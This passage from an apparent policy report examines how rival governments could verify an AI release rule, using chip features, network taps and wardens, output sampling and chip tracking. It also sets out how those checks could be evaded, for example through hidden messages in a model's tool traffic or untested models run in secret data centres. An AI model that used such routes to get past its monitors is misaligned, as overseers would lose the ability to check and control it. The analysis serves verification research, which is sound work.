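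The main objection is that neither side could be sure what else was in the chip. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Existing security features also have a poor record. Intel counted 55 new flaws in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for confidential computing and roots of trust. Fixing a flaw in the hardware itself may require a new chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Cankaya wants researchers to stop trying to build an advanced processor that two rivals can both trust, because nuclear experts have tried for 30 years to build devices that rivals can both trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

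Developing new chips would also take 18 months to 4 years, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and it would take another 4 years to get enough of them into use. A programme that began in 2027 would therefore be ready between 2032 and 2035. Ansari worries that by then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, making it harder to get every manufacturer to include the features.

Harack and colleagues think that governments could develop and install outside equipment in as little as several months. That timeline is plausible for taps at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that these would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the site they monitor. The timeline is less plausible for taps between individual chips, which Baker and colleagues say would require changes to some of the most advanced equipment in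 the data centre.

Rivals that wanted an agreement soon would do better to start with outside equipment such as taps, because it works with the chips they already have and lets each side rely on devices it made itself. They could still fund research on new chips, which might one day do something that taps cannot. For example, a chip that stops working without regular approval would be of little use in a secret data centre.

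### What exists in late 2026

Most of the equipment exists only in parts. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their combined tap and warden in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. The gap may not be hard to close, since researchers at Rice University built a working warden from a programmable network switch in 2020. But that warden had a single trusted owner, and nobody has yet built one that two sides that distrust each other could share. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

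The engineering company Amodo Design is testing several of the other parts, including optical splitters for high-speed cables and the memory-wiping method. It also supplied the equipment for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), an experiment from November that measured the electric current drawn by an NVIDIA H200. The recordings include periods in which the chip was secretly training a model while supposedly serving one, which makes the test more demanding than most earlier work. Ansari, for example, describes software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. The November experiment still covered only one type of chip in a laboratory, and monitoring a data centre with 100,000 chips under a rival's control would be much harder.

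There is no sign that any two states have built a shared evaluation environment or a mutually verified data centre.

### Applying the designs to one rule

Suppose the two governments nevertheless agree on the release rule. A model passes if it gives no more than 50 harmful answers to the institute's 1,000 prompts. The steps would depend on very different levels of technology:

| Step | Method | State of the method in late 2026 |
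|---|---|---|
| The developer fixes which model it will release | Hashes of the weights, filters and settings | Works now |
| The institute tests the model | Three clusters in a closed environment | Not built |
| Both sides accept the grader | Trial runs on public models | No agreed method |
| The verifier records what the developer serves after release | Taps and wardens | Simulated in software |
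| The verifier checks that customers get the tested model | Rerunning a random sample of answers | Works on small models; unproved for most frontier models |
| The two sides settle a failed check | Agreed stages of investigation | Not agreed |
| The verifier looks for untested models elsewhere | Tracking chips, inspections and intelligence | No reliable method |

The sampling itself would be easy, since a larger number of customers does not require more checks.

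Explaining all the traffic would be much harder. A data centre's cables also carry maintenance commands, software updates and other companies' data, and the prover would have to account for all outgoing data. Models that browse the web or operate other software make this worse, because they send requests and receive replies that no one can predict. Harack and colleagues think this use of tools may raise unsolvable problems. The evaluation environment could use the tap's recorded replies instead of revisiting the websites, but those replies wouldn't show whether an odd request was part of the model's work or a hidden message.

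The rule would also leave a large gap if it covered only public releases, because the developer could still use an untested model for its own research or give it to the army. One of Cankaya's sample rules requires approval for internal use as well, but governments would be much less willing to accept that rule.

### Undeclared data centres

None of these systems can monitor a building the verifier does not know about. The developer could pass the test in a declared data centre, answer every later check honestly and still run an untested model somewhere else. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their design.

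The possibility of a secret data centre also weakens deterrence at the declared sites. Suppose the taps at those sites would catch a violation 95 per cent of the time, but the verifier has only a 5 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre. A sensible cheater would use the secret one. If it stood to gain $10 billion and the penalty were $100 billion, its expected penalty would be only $5 billion, so cheating would be profitable however good the taps were.

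The verifier could use satellites to look for large sites, or track purchases of power and cooling equipment. But Baker and colleagues point out that a government could put a data centre underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, and NVIDIA sells a rack of 72 AI chips that could fit in an ordinary office building.

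Tracking the chips may work better. Baker and colleagues suggest following each chip from manufacture to destruction, with inspectors checking a random sample. If 2,000 of one million registered chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 1,500 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gone. However, the register would have to be complete. By one estimate, NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, and nobody kept a shared record of where they went. Harack and colleagues add that the best gaming chips are almost as powerful as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover or restrict gaming chips too.

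The verifier can also check the release rule without finding the data centre, because a company can't hide a model it sells to the public. The verifier could buy access under another name, save some of the answers and ask to have them compared with the tested model's inside the evaluation environment. A mismatch would be evidence of a violation. This check wouldn't work for an untested model used only by the prover's own government.
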